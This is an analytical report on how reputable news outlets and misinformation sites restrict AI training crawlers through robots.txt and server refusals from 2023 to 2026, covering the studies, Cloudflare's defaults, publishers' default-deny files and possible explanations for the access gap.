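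No choice of denominator makes the median consistent with the other figures. A median above 25 and an upper quartile near 50 would also imply a mean of at least 18 for the same sites, so the third statement conflicts with the first as well as the second. An error in that one plot, or in its description, seems the most likely explanation. The version published at the Web Conference in 2026 keeps all three statements. The paper identifies a public dataset, and recounting the names in each file should resolve the conflict.

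The 60.0% and 9.1% figures don't depend on any of this, because they count a site once whether it disallows one agent or 54. The average is also less useful, even when calculated correctly. It counts Anthropic-AI, ClaudeBot and Claude-Web separately, though all three belong to one company, and a site that copies a long list will score far higher than one that disallows only the four or five crawlers that matter. The three sites that disallowed the most agents, 54 each, were arkansasonline.com, timesfreepress.com and nwaonline.com. All three belong to the same newspaper group, WEHCO Media, so their lists probably reflect a single decision.

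### Files that close a site without naming AI crawlers

A search for names also misses default-deny files, which admit only the crawlers they list. Suppose a newspaper publishes this one:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: Bingbot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The wildcard group blocks GPTBot, CCBot and ClaudeBot from the whole site. A program that searches only for the names of AI crawlers finds one, ChatGPT-User, with full access, and wrongly records that the site restricts no AI crawlers. Google's *Useful robots.txt rules* includes a simpler file of this kind, which admits only Google's news crawler. That file names no AI crawlers, so the program could not distinguish it from a file whose owner had never thought about AI.

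Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues don't state how they treated wildcard groups, but their results suggest that they counted only agents listed by name. They describe the agents they counted as "declared" in the file. The stronger evidence is that no site in their data disallowed more than 54 of the 63 agents. If wildcard rules had counted, any site that disallowed all agents with a plain `Disallow: /` would have scored 63, and the more than 3,600 files very likely included at least one such site. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of the websites behind an image-and-text training dataset, follows the same convention. It uses categories from an earlier audit by Longpre and colleagues, and a site must list an agent to fall into any of them.

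The omission means that both headline figures are lower limits. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4.0% of the million most visited websites disallowed even Google's search crawler from the whole site, which is a rough guide to how many sites block all crawlers. If 4% of misinformation sites did so without naming an AI crawler, their figure would rise from 9.1% to about 13%. This calculation leaves out default-deny files that make an exception for Google, but these were probably still rare among news sites in May 2025. About half of all misinformation sites would have needed a default-deny file to close the gap between the two groups, which isn't credible.

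The error is likely to be larger today, and it now falls mostly on the reputable side. According to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, The Atlantic began blocking AI bots by default at the end of 2025, the magazine publisher People Inc. in early 2026, and Reuters and Time in May 2026. When People Inc. replaced its list of banned bots with a list of approved ones, the number of user agents it blocked rose from roughly 2,100 to more than 30,000. Reuters does its blocking in robots.txt, but the other publishers may not all do so. A publisher that replaces a long list of AI names with a default-deny file has become stricter, yet it would drop out of a count like the 60.0%. If enough publishers did this, repeating the 2025 method would show the access gap shrinking while it was in fact growing.

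Counting every wildcard rule overstates how many sites restrict AI crawlers, because most wildcard groups only keep crawlers out of places such as login pages and search results. *robots.txt as strategic intent analysis of large publishers practices and policies*, by the consultancy FT Strategies, covers the files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026. Of these publishers, 66 restricted at least one AI crawler if inherited wildcard rules counted, and 60 if only rules that named an AI crawler counted. Fifty-seven fully blocked at least one AI crawler. The consultancy warns that some of the inherited restrictions may be routine site administration. It chose the publishers to show a range of practices, so the figures don't carry over to news sites in general.

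A better method than searching for crawler names is to work out which group of rules applies to each crawler and what that group allows. Mehri and colleagues did this for 22 user agents on six addresses per site, and recorded whether the deciding rule named the crawler. Of the 18 startups that blocked an AI training crawler, 15 named it and three blocked it through a wildcard group. A search for names would have missed those three.

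Even this method requires a careful definition of a full disallow. Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* describes Reuters' file as listing approved crawlers and closing "most of the site" to the rest. A program that counts a full disallow only when every path is closed could classify Reuters as partly restricted, even though an unapproved crawler may get few or none of its articles.

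### How to make the comparison today

A researcher who wanted to repeat the comparison could combine the better parts of these studies:

1. Fix the two lists, the crawler names and the counting rules before fetching anything. Record the date of the ratings, and keep a middle group, such as outlets that MBFC grades as Mixed.

2. Request the homepage and robots.txt file of every site within a few days, from more than one country, and save each response with its status code. Keep separate counts for missing files, refusals (401, 403 and 429), server errors and sites that are offline. Check that the response really is a robots.txt file: 11 of the 496 files that Mehri and colleagues parsed were ordinary web pages served at that address.

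3. Run each file through a parser that follows the 2022 standard. Ask whether each crawler may fetch the homepage, a recent article and an older article, and note whether a named group or the wildcard decided the answer. If a newspaper keeps its articles on a subdomain, read that subdomain's file, because it has its own rules.

4. Report GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Google-Extended separately, and keep training crawlers apart from retrieval crawlers. Treat several names for the same company's training crawler as one. Look separately for the proposed shared name for AI training, since a wildcard group doesn't cover it.

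5. Use all working sites as the main denominator. Publish the share that closes its articles to each crawler under any rule next to the share that does so by name, so that readers can compare the result with the 2025 figures and see how much default-deny files add.

6. Give a confidence interval for every share, then repeat the calculation with each group of sites that has the same owner or an identical robots.txt file counted as one. If the gap narrows a lot, a few large publishers or networks of imitation local papers are producing much of it.

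## Testing which sites refuse AI crawlers outright

Some servers block crawlers without any rule in robots.txt, so Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested the sites on their two lists. They requested each homepage under different names and compared the responses. Misinformation sites refused requests under ClaudeBot's name about as often as reputable sites did, although hardly any misinformation sites disallow ClaudeBot in robots.txt.

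### How the test works

The method comes from Liu and colleagues, who had used it on the web's most popular sites. A program requests the same page several times and changes only the user agent, so if the server answers differently, the name is the likely reason. The version for news sites had four steps:

1. Request the homepage under a neutral, made-up name, and keep the site only if it returns the page.
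2. Request the homepage again as ClaudeBot, and again as Anthropic-AI.
3. Request it once more under the neutral name. Drop the site if the answer differs from the first one, because something other than the crawler's name has changed.
4. Count a remaining site as refusing a crawler if it served the neutral visitor but not that crawler.

The researchers sent all the requests from one location to rule out differences between countries. They chose the two Anthropic crawler names because site owners often disallow them and because Anthropic had not published its crawlers' network addresses. Without those addresses, a site that wanted to block Anthropic would probably have to do it by name.

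The first neutral request succeeded at 2,877 reputable and 576 misinformation sites. The final one removed another 14 and 11.

| Crawler refused | Reputable | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 711 (24.8%) | 147 (25.6%) |
| Anthropic-AI | 516 (18.0%) | 58 (10.2%) |
| Both | 486 (16.9%) | 56 (9.8%) |
| ClaudeBot only | 225 (about 8%) | 91 (about 16%) |

The 0.8-point difference for ClaudeBot has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the data are consistent with a small gap in either direction but not with one as large as the gap in robots.txt. For sites that refuse both names, the gap is 7 points, with a margin of error of about 3.

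Reputable and misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot at equal rates, but the last row, which follows from the other three, shows that misinformation sites were twice as likely to refuse ClaudeBot while serving Anthropic-AI. ClaudeBot is a working crawler that appears in server logs, whereas Liu and colleagues found no documentation for Anthropic-AI. A host reacting to heavy traffic would block only ClaudeBot, while someone copying a list of AI names would probably block both. If so, refusing both is the better sign of an objection to AI. Reputable sites refused both more often.

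### Refusals and robots.txt rules barely overlap

Of the 486 reputable sites that refused both crawler names, 230 (47.3%) also disallowed both in robots.txt. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites did. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues conclude that reputable sites' refusals match their stated rules more closely than misinformation sites' do.

Most of that contrast reflects how common the rules are in each group. About 42% of all reputable sites with a robots.txt file disallowed ClaudeBot, so an overlap of around 40% would appear even if refusals had nothing to do with robots.txt. Among misinformation sites, fewer than 3% disallowed either name, so chance alone would produce one or two matches among 56. Reputable sites that refuse Anthropic's crawlers are only slightly more likely than other reputable sites to disallow them in robots.txt. Only about one in five of the reputable sites that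 disallow both names also refuse both.

Elsewhere on the web, sites that refuse a crawler usually have no matching rule in robots.txt. Liu and colleagues tested the 10,000 most popular sites of October 2024 and found that 1,433 refused both Anthropic crawler names, but only 35 of those also restricted them in robots.txt. They couldn't test 1,487 sites because those sites refused their program under any name. Of the remaining 8,513, 16.8% refused both names, almost exactly the rate for reputable news. Reputable news sites therefore differ from popular sites in what they write in robots.txt rather than in how often they refuse these crawlers.

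### Why a site might refuse a crawler that its robots.txt allows

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't investigate why sites refuse crawlers, but a site's owner may not have chosen to do so. Many owners leave security to a hosting company or an intermediary such as Cloudflare, which receives visitors' requests before they reach the site. Liu and colleagues call some of these services black boxes because the customer can't see which crawlers they block. A misinformation publisher could buy protection against spam and attacks and unknowingly block ClaudeBot as well.

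Cloudflare also offered a setting that let site owners block AI crawlers with one click. This helps owners who don't know which crawlers visit their sites, and Cloudflare thought many of its customers were unaware of the busiest ones. *Declare your AIndependence*, the company's announcement of the setting, reported that ByteDance's ByteSpider had visited 40% of the sites Cloudflare protected and GPTBot 35%.

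Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's AI-blocking setting by turning it on and off on their own website and sending requests under more than 600 names. The setting blocked 17 AI user agents. They then looked for the same pattern on 2,018 popular sites that used Cloudflare. If a site refused the Anthropic names, they tried again under the names of two ordinary automation tools, which a general rule against automated traffic would also block. Only 107 sites (5.7% of those they could classify) had clearly turned on the AI setting. At about 7% of sites, they couldn't tell whether the AI setting or a general rule was responsible. General bot protection may therefore account for more than half of the refusals across all the sites tested.

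That general rule covered AI crawlers that Cloudflare had not verified, which at the time included ClaudeBot but not GPTBot. A site using it could therefore refuse Anthropic's crawler and still serve OpenAI's, so the 25.6% for misinformation sites may be too high for AI crawlers in general.

### Cloudflare's defaults in 2026

Defaults matter here because they apply even to owners who have never thought about AI crawlers, whatever they publish. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, according to the company's July 2026 announcement, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker). Until mid-2025, Cloudflare let AI crawlers in by default. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) reported that it had switched to blocking them unless the owner opted in. The robots.txt comparison dates from May 2025, so the new default can't explain the refusals if the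 researchers tested the homepages at about the same time.

Lee and Becker announced new Cloudflare defaults from 15 September 2026. On pages with advertising, new domains would block training crawlers and agents that fetch pages for a user. Search crawlers would still be allowed. Free accounts would also move to these defaults unless their owners opted out, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*.

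The July plan would also have shut out Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot wherever a customer blocked training, because their operators use them for both search and training. Cloudflare changed this before the deadline. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes the four training settings that customers now have:

| Setting | Training-only crawlers, such as ClaudeBot | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
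|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search, with a robots.txt request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked |

About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, and Rijo reports that those blocks now also produce a robots.txt rule. This could distort later comparisons between news and misinformation sites. A misinformation site that had blocked training crawlers only through Cloudflare may now have a robots.txt rule too. The gap between the two groups in robots.txt restrictions would then shrink without any change in which crawlers can get the pages.

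The advertising rule can also make the homepage test misleading. If a site's articles carry advertising but its homepage doesn't, ClaudeBot can fetch the homepage but none of the articles, and the test would count the site as open. The default may not apply to sites funded by donations or sales of their own products.

### What the test misses

The researchers' program only pretended to be ClaudeBot. A server that recognises crawlers by network address could refuse the program as an impostor and serve the real crawler, or serve the program and refuse the real crawler. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect refusals based on address alone. This limitation is serious for GPTBot and CCBot, whose operators publish the crawlers' addresses, but Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested neither.

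The first step of the test excludes sites that refuse all simple programs. Of the working sites on the two lists, about 13% of the reputable ones and 14% of the misinformation ones failed to return a page to the neutral visitor. Many of them probably refuse AI crawlers too, so refusal rates in both groups are likely to be higher than measured. Because the two shares are close, including these sites would not create a gap between the groups' refusal rates for ClaudeBot.

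The test can miss paywalls. Newspapers with paywalls usually leave the homepage open and charge for the articles, so the test counts them as open even though a crawler may receive only the opening lines of each story. Paywalls are presumably more common among reputable outlets, in which case the test understates how much of their reporting is closed.

Some servers return a success code to an unwanted crawler but send it a CAPTCHA or a fake page. Liu and colleagues looked for these by comparing response lengths and checking the differences by hand. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also recorded response sizes, but they don't explain whether they counted a change in size as a refusal.

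Temporary faults can have the opposite effect, because a server that fails during the ClaudeBot request appears to have refused it. Misinformation sites seem less stable, since 1.9% stopped working between the two neutral requests, compared with 0.5% of reputable sites. Faults at that rate could add perhaps two percentage points to the figure for misinformation sites, but correcting for this would still leave it close to the figure for reputable sites.

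### Publishers' move to hard blocking

News publishers have become stricter since the test, and several, including Reuters and People Inc., now admit only bots they have approved. Josh London of Reuters told Digiday that the agency saw an imbalance between the value it provides and the value it gets back. Reuters says the change hasn't reduced its traffic, according to Search Engine Journal, which also reports that publishing executives hope blocking will push AI companies towards licensing deals.

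People Inc.'s total of blocked user agents jumped to more than 30,000, but it includes every unapproved name that turns up, even misspelled, invented and obsolete ones. It therefore isn't a count of AI companies, and it is a poor measure of how much crawling the publisher has stopped.

Smaller outlets are also blocking AI crawlers. Nakashima (2026) reported in November, in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, that Bay City News, a local news organisation in the San Francisco area, started blocking bots after they ignored its robots.txt file. In France, Le Monde has taken what Digiday's *Le Monde blocked the bots* calls a hard-block stance. In the same article, an executive at Fastly, which delivers web pages for publishers, says the company now has to run bot detection on every request, partly because some firms scrape sites with automated browsers on rented servers.

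Blocking may lead more crawlers to disguise themselves. Digiday reported that the head of TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to publishers' sites, advised against blanket blocking for that reason. TollBit earns money when publishers sell access instead of refusing it, but the argument is sound, because a crawler that gives its real name is the easiest to block.

The 2025 version of the test would also fail on servers that enforce an approved list. These servers would refuse the unknown neutral name as well as ClaudeBot, so the test would exclude the strictest publishers at the first step. Liu and colleagues' version partly avoids this problem because its neutral visitor is an automated browser that identifies itself as ordinary Chrome.

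### Whether misinformation is still more open

A crawler that gives its real name and obeys robots.txt can't collect a site's pages if robots.txt disallows it or the site refuses its requests. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the combined effect on ClaudeBot, assuming the tested sites had the same robots.txt rules as all working sites on the lists.

| Closed to ClaudeBot | Reputable | Misinformation |
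|---|---|---|
| By robots.txt | about 40% | about 2% |
| By refusal | 25% | 26% |
| By either | 49–57% | 26–28% |

(The ranges allow for the unknown number of sites that refuse only ClaudeBot and also disallow it.)

Counting outright refusals narrows the gap between the shares of misinformation and reputable sites open to ClaudeBot from 38 percentage points to between 22 and 32. The ratio between those shares changes much less, because refusals remove about a quarter of each group. Based on robots.txt alone, a misinformation site is about 1.6 times as likely as a reputable one to be open to ClaudeBot. With refusals included, it is 1.4 to 1.7 times as likely.

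Misinformation sites are therefore still more open than news outlets to a crawler that follows robots.txt, although a quarter of them refused ClaudeBot. The test found no difference between the groups for a crawler that gives its real name but ignores robots.txt. Neither result necessarily applies to CCBot, the crawler behind the open corpora, because either group could refuse CCBot and ClaudeBot at different rates.

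## How the gap grew from 2023 to 2026 and what explains it

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few sites restricted the crawlers that supply AI training data, and the kind of site made little difference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted about 15,000 websites by how evenly US Democrats and Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. In September 2022, 2.6% of the sites with a balanced audience and 3.0% of those with a strongly one-sided audience disallowed CCBot. By September 2025, 18.5% of the balanced sites disallowed GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the one-sided ones. These figures suggest that the access gap is recent, though they don't measure it directly, because a site's audience is a poor guide to its accuracy.

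### Most of the rise came in four months

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues followed the two groups back to 2023 with the Internet Archive's copies of their robots.txt files, at six dates four months apart. The share of reputable sites with a full disallow for at least one AI crawler rose from 23% on 1 September 2023 to 50% on 1 January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60% on 1 May 2025. Among misinformation sites it rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period. (The 9.1% in earlier sections comes from files that the researchers fetched themselves.)

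Almost three quarters of the increase among reputable sites therefore came in the first four months. OpenAI had published GPTBot's name and instructions for blocking it on 7 August 2023, and Google followed with Google-Extended on 28 September. Before each announcement, publishers had no way to block that company's AI training specifically.

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, checked archived files for every available day of 2023 from the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. In most of these countries, some publishers blocked OpenAI as soon as they could. By the end of the year, 48% of the sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. None of the sites that blocked either company reversed its decision that year.

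The rates for single crawlers show what happened next:

| Full disallow on | Reputable: GPTBot | Reputable: CCBot | Reputable: ClaudeBot | Misinformation: GPTBot | Misinformation: CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sept 2023 | 16.3% | 4.8% | – | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 Jan 2024 | 45.1% | 32.8% | – | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 May 2024 | 52.8% | 40.6% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 1 Sept 2024 | 52.4% | 42.9% | 17.2% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
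| 1 Jan 2025 | 52.0% | 47.9% | 38.0% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| 1 May 2025 | 52.5% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

(A dash means that ClaudeBot was not yet among the ten names that reputable sites disallowed most often.)

Although Common Crawl had been collecting pages since 2008, the share of reputable sites that disallowed its crawler, CCBot, rose from 4.8% to 32.8% in the four months after OpenAI announced GPTBot. Publishers evidently blocked other crawlers when they blocked OpenAI's.

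The share of reputable sites that disallow GPTBot has hardly changed since May 2024. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites for GPTBot was widest then, at 51 percentage points, and had narrowed to 48 a year later. The ratio between the two groups' rates fell much more, from 27 to 11, but only because the number of misinformation sites that disallowed GPTBot rose from about 10 to about 25. The gap for CCBot, which matters more for the open corpora, however, kept growing until January 2025.

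### Some of the growth probably came from a few owners

Between September 2024 and January 2025, the share of reputable sites that disallowed PerplexityBot rose from 18% to 39%. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues link this to reports that the crawler ignored robots.txt, and to a cease-and-desist letter that the New York Times sent to Perplexity. But the rates for ClaudeBot, Anthropic-AI, Claude-Web and the much less well-known omgilibot rose by 19 to 21 points each in the same four months, which bad press about Perplexity wouldn't explain. It seems more likely that about 600 sites added the same long list of crawlers, perhaps because a few newspaper chains updated a template that all their papers share. Many unrelated publishers could have produced a similar pattern by copying the same public list, but they would be less likely to do it all at once.

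An earlier episode fits the Perplexity explanation better. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 28 sites, all but one of them reputable, that had explicitly allowed an AI crawler and later blocked it completely. Twenty-six of these went from partly restricting PerplexityBot to disallowing it altogether, all in July 2024, a month after the first reports that it ignored such rules. The researchers take this as evidence that publishers follow AI news and keep their robots.txt files up to date. Whoever changed these files was clearly paying attention, but 26 sites are less than 1% of the reputable list. They also probably shared an owner or a web team, because partial rules for AI crawlers are rare and all 26 sites had one for the same crawler.

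### Counts from late 2025 and 2026

The biggest news sites have become somewhat stricter since the main study. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette, reported that 79% of almost 100 top UK and US sites blocked at least one of six training crawlers in January 2026. In February 2024, Press Gazette had found that 61 of 106 big sites (58%) blocked at least one AI crawler. The two counts used different lists of sites, so the 21-point rise is approximate.

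The share of the largest US outlets blocking AI crawlers had little room to rise. The Reuters Institute found that 79% of the most widely used US news sites already blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023, probably 11 of 14, since one site's file was missing. Two years later, BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, the analysis behind the Press Gazette figures, reported that 81% of the top 50 US news sites blocked a training crawler.

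A few publishers have switched to robots.txt files that block every bot they haven't approved. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones, Reuters and Time all did so in May 2026. The Dow Jones files cover The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, and the Journal's lists more than 60 approved bots. Time allows about 70, including some that keep its own website running, according to Digiday.

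The practice is still rare. Deck cites a count by Known Agents, a company that sells bot analytics to publishers, in which about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers disallowed all bots by default in November 2026. Many of those 20 or so sites belong to News Corp, the parent company of Dow Jones, including The Times and The Sun in the UK and The Australian. Other publishers still work from lists of names, and the lists are short. Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* puts the average publisher's coverage at 21% of the AI scrapers it knows about. (Known Agents has an interest in publishers finding their files inadequate.)

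All these 2026 counts cover large or leading publishers. The latest published count that includes misinformation sites appears to be Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's from September 2025, in which 3.7% of outlets with low factual reporting disallowed GPTBot. Nobody seems to have repeated it in 2026, so the current size of the access gap is unknown. The gap is unlikely to have closed, since well over 40% of misinformation sites would have had to add a rule in about a year. Cloudflare's automatic robots.txt rules may have narrowed it a little.

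### Popularity explains only part of the gap

The reputable list contains more popular sites, which tend to have more money and staff, but this seems to explain only part of the gap. Across all kinds of websites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited disallowed GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 10.6% of the top million. The rate for the top thousand is 2.4 times the rate for the top million, whereas reputable sites disallowed GPTBot 11 times as often as misinformation sites in May 2025.

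Among news sites, popularity also seems to have a modest effect on blocking. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75% of 30 large newspaper publishers had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with a little under 60% of the top 500 news sites. At the end of 2023, the Reuters Institute found that 32% of outlets reaching at least 20% of a country's online news audience blocked Google's AI crawler, compared with 22% of those reaching less than 10%. The difference was much smaller for OpenAI.

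Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the Tranco ranking of websites to compare the popularity of the 1,908 reputable and 45 misinformation sites with a full disallow. The two groups matched for roughly the first 10,000 places in the ranking and then diverged, so the researchers concluded that popularity alone doesn't determine how a site treats AI crawlers.

The conclusion is probably right, but this comparison is weak support for it because it leaves out the sites without a full disallow. Testing whether popularity explains the gap requires knowing what share of sites at a given rank restrict AI crawlers, and the researchers measured this only for the top misinformation sites. Of the 14 working ones in the top 10,000, nine had no full disallow for any AI crawler and one had no robots.txt file. The other four (29%) had a full disallow for at least one AI crawler, which is three times the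 rate for misinformation sites in general, but with so few sites the 95% interval runs from 12% to 55%. Popular misinformation sites may therefore be stricter than obscure ones, but they are probably not as strict as the average reputable site, let alone a reputable site with the same traffic.

### Owners who could have edited the file

Misinformation sites often have no robots.txt file, possibly because nobody there has the skill or time to write one. Missing files explain very little of the gap, which is about 51 points with or without the sites that lack the file.

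Even the sites that have a robots.txt file may have got it from their publishing software and never looked at it, but some owners clearly edited theirs. In four of the six archived snapshots, misinformation sites disallowed Huawei's PetalBot more often than any other AI crawler, and in May 2024 twice as many of them disallowed PetalBot as GPTBot. Whoever wrote those rules could have disallowed GPTBot too by adding one more line.

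Staff may also matter because they keep track of which crawlers exist. Steinacker-Olsztyn makes this point in Fast Company Middle East's *Misinformation sites have an open-door policy for AI scrapers*, calling reputable sites' ability to keep up with AI developers' practices the study's "biggest takeaway". This explanation would fit the timing in late 2023, when publishers reacted within weeks to an announcement that most site owners had probably never heard of. However, a site with nobody to follow the news is hard to distinguish from one whose owner followed it and didn't mind the crawlers.

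### Lawsuits and lost readers came too late or made no difference

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The archived files behind the 50% figure all date from before 1 January 2024, so nearly all of those publishers had restricted AI crawlers before the lawsuit, and it can't have caused the main jump. Litigation may have contributed to later growth, since a publisher that is thinking of suing has a reason to put its objection on record.

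Zhao and Berman tested whether publishers blocked AI crawlers because they were losing readers. They checked whether a site was more likely to block for the first time in the week after its traffic fell. They found no relationship in any of their three sources of traffic data.

They also estimated how blocking affected visits by comparing publishers that had blocked AI crawlers with publishers that hadn't yet or never did. Visits to the large newspapers fell by about 7% in the six weeks after they blocked the crawlers, relative to the others. A panel of people's browsing showed a similar drop, which suggests that the missing visits weren't simply bots, although the panel estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The main estimate is also uncertain, because it rests on 30 publishers, its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 13%, and the effect is no longer statistically distinguishable from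 zero after about 20 weeks. Sites ranked 101 to 500 showed no sign of a loss.

If the loss is real, the biggest publishers gave up some of their audience by blocking AI crawlers, and some of them unblocked the crawlers in 2024. The loss doesn't explain why misinformation sites kept allowing crawlers, because most of these sites are small and their owners couldn't have known about a loss that nobody had yet measured.

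### Content that AI companies might pay for

The best-supported explanation is commercial. News publishers own text that AI companies want, and they give it away if they leave their sites open to crawlers.

Restrictions are most common in news and publishing. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, examined 11,100 of the world's most popular sites in 2026. It found that 64% of newspaper sites named at least one AI crawler in a disallow rule, followed by 49% in publishing, 43% in mass media and 33% in sports. The rate was 2% to 3% in transport, logistics and utilities.

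Publishers are also more likely to block crawlers that give them little in return. BuzzStream found that 75% of top news sites blocked CCBot and 62% blocked GPTBot, but only 17% blocked Perplexity-User, a retrieval crawler that can bring readers back through links. Harry Clarkson-Bennett of The Telegraph told BuzzStream that publishers block AI bots "because there’s almost no value exchange".

The publishers with default-deny files say they are bargaining. Nolly Evans of Dow Jones told Nieman Lab that the new files signal to outsiders that they "must negotiate and partner directly with us for content access". The Journal's approved list includes three OpenAI bots, and OpenAI has a licensing deal with News Corp worth more than $250 million, according to Deck. Reuters approves a bot if it brings in licence fees, traffic or advertising income, or helps to run the site. Another motive is the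 cost of serving bots. Alphonse Hardel of Reuters told Digiday that the savings from serving fewer of them almost cover the fee of the company that does the blocking.

On this explanation, misinformation sites stay open to AI crawlers partly because nobody is likely to offer them a licence. This could also explain why surprisingly few outlets with mixed factual reporting restrict crawlers, if AI companies have little interest in paying for their work either.

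The commercial explanation fits the differences between countries less well. At the end of 2023, the share of top news sites that blocked OpenAI ranged from 79% in the US to 20% in Mexico and Poland, although leading Polish newspapers also have archives worth licensing. The Reuters Institute noticed that the rates roughly followed rankings of how advanced each country is in AI, so awareness or the chance of a deal may have mattered more than the value of the text. These differences also complicate the comparison between news outlets and misinformation sites. If the misinformation list contained more sites from countries where few publishers block, that alone would produce part of the gap.

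At that time, 57% of legacy print outlets blocked OpenAI, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of news outlets that began online. Print publishers arguably have the most text to sell. But AI companies are unlikely to approach many of the outlets on the reputable list for a deal. Search Engine Journal points out that small publishers can block crawlers but lack Reuters' leverage, and may find no one willing to negotiate. Many of them may have blocked because their parent company did, or because blocking had become normal in the industry.

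Some outlets with plenty of content to sell still allow AI crawlers. Seven of the 50 biggest sites in Tobitt's report, including Politico and The Independent, allowed all 11 AI crawlers. The Reuters Institute suggests that one reason is that some publishers want their journalism to appear when people use AI for news.

### Politics

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets disallowed GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. In January 2024, Wired had similarly found that none of the leading right-wing outlets in a group of 44 US news sites blocked AI crawlers. Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report, all well known on the right, were among the seven sites in Tobitt's report that let in every crawler.

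The New York Post, the Daily Mail and The Telegraph are conservative, yet they blocked all the crawlers in the same count, so these figures don't show that right-wing publishers in general want AI models to learn from them. All three are large commercial publishers with as much to sell as their liberal competitors.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's other measure, based on who shares a site's links, shows almost no difference between left and right. Among sites with a strongly Democratic audience, 7.3% barred GPTBot, compared with 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. The large left-right difference in the MBFC figures may therefore have more to do with which outlets MBFC has rated. Its low-credibility sources lean right more than twice as often as left, so the 4.1% for right-leaning outlets and the 3.7% for inaccurate ones may describe many of the same sites. Splitting each political group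 by factual reporting grade would show how much of the difference is due to accuracy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti have the data for this but report the two ratings separately.

### Neglect, or a wish to influence AI models

Brewster and colleagues wrote in 2024 that disinformation sites from Russia, China and Iran, along with conspiracy and health-hoax sites, are "only too happy" to have AI models train on their content. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told Fast Company Middle East he wasn't surprised that such sites would want AI companies to crawl them. This is plausible for propaganda outlets, which exist to spread a message, but neither source gives evidence of what the owners intend.

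The robots.txt figures can be explained without assuming that misinformation sites want to influence what chatbots say. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 3.7% of outlets with low factual reporting restrict GPTBot, close to the 4.0% of shopping sites that do, and shops presumably have no such aim. Most websites have never restricted AI crawlers, so an explanation of the gap should focus on why reputable news publishers do.

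A site owner who wants to attract AI crawlers can name and allow them in robots.txt. Under the standard, this has no effect unless another rule would block them, but some owners do it anyway. It is rare on misinformation sites. Going by the averages in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' paper, the 493 robots.txt files from misinformation sites contain about 380 mentions of AI crawlers, of which only about 18 allow full access. Even if each of those came from a different site, they would cover less than 4% of the group. Newspapers are among the sites most likely to block AI crawlers by name, but they are also among the most likely to allow them explicitly. In Zyte's data, 10% of newspaper sites explicitly allowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 1.8% of all sites.

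The server tests suggest the same thing. About a quarter of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot, and an owner eager to influence AI models would presumably want to fix that, though the owner may not know about it.

Some owners may still leave their sites open to AI crawlers because they want chatbots to repeat their claims. But a site is open unless its owner blocks crawlers, so an owner who has never thought about AI can publish the same robots.txt file. Counting these files therefore can't show which owners want to influence models.

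### How a study could separate the remaining explanations

Part of the work needs only public data. A researcher could take outlets of every combination of accuracy and political leaning, collect their archived robots.txt files month by month from 2022, and record when each first restricted a training crawler. The researcher would also need to match the outlets by country, language and popularity, count those with the same owner as one decision, and record how each outlet earns money. If the commercial explanation is right, subscription newspapers should have restricted crawlers early, while accurate non-profit newsrooms that let anyone republish their work should mostly have stayed open. If accuracy itself matters, a gap should remain between accurate and inaccurate outlets with the same business model.

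The archived files would also help to identify owners who have neglected theirs. An owner who has revised the file several times since August 2023 without mentioning an AI crawler has at least had the opportunity to restrict one. A file that hasn't changed since 2019 is not evidence of the owner's view of AI crawlers.

Cloudflare's defaults offer a better test of whether misinformation sites want AI companies to have their pages. Owners who did nothing used to let training crawlers in, but new sites on Cloudflare now block them from pages with advertising unless the owner changes the setting. If misinformation sites turn the block off much more often than shops or hobby sites with similar traffic, that would be the first real evidence that they do want AI companies to have their pages. Cloudflare has the records to check this, and outsiders could estimate it by requesting pages from new sites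 under crawlers' names.

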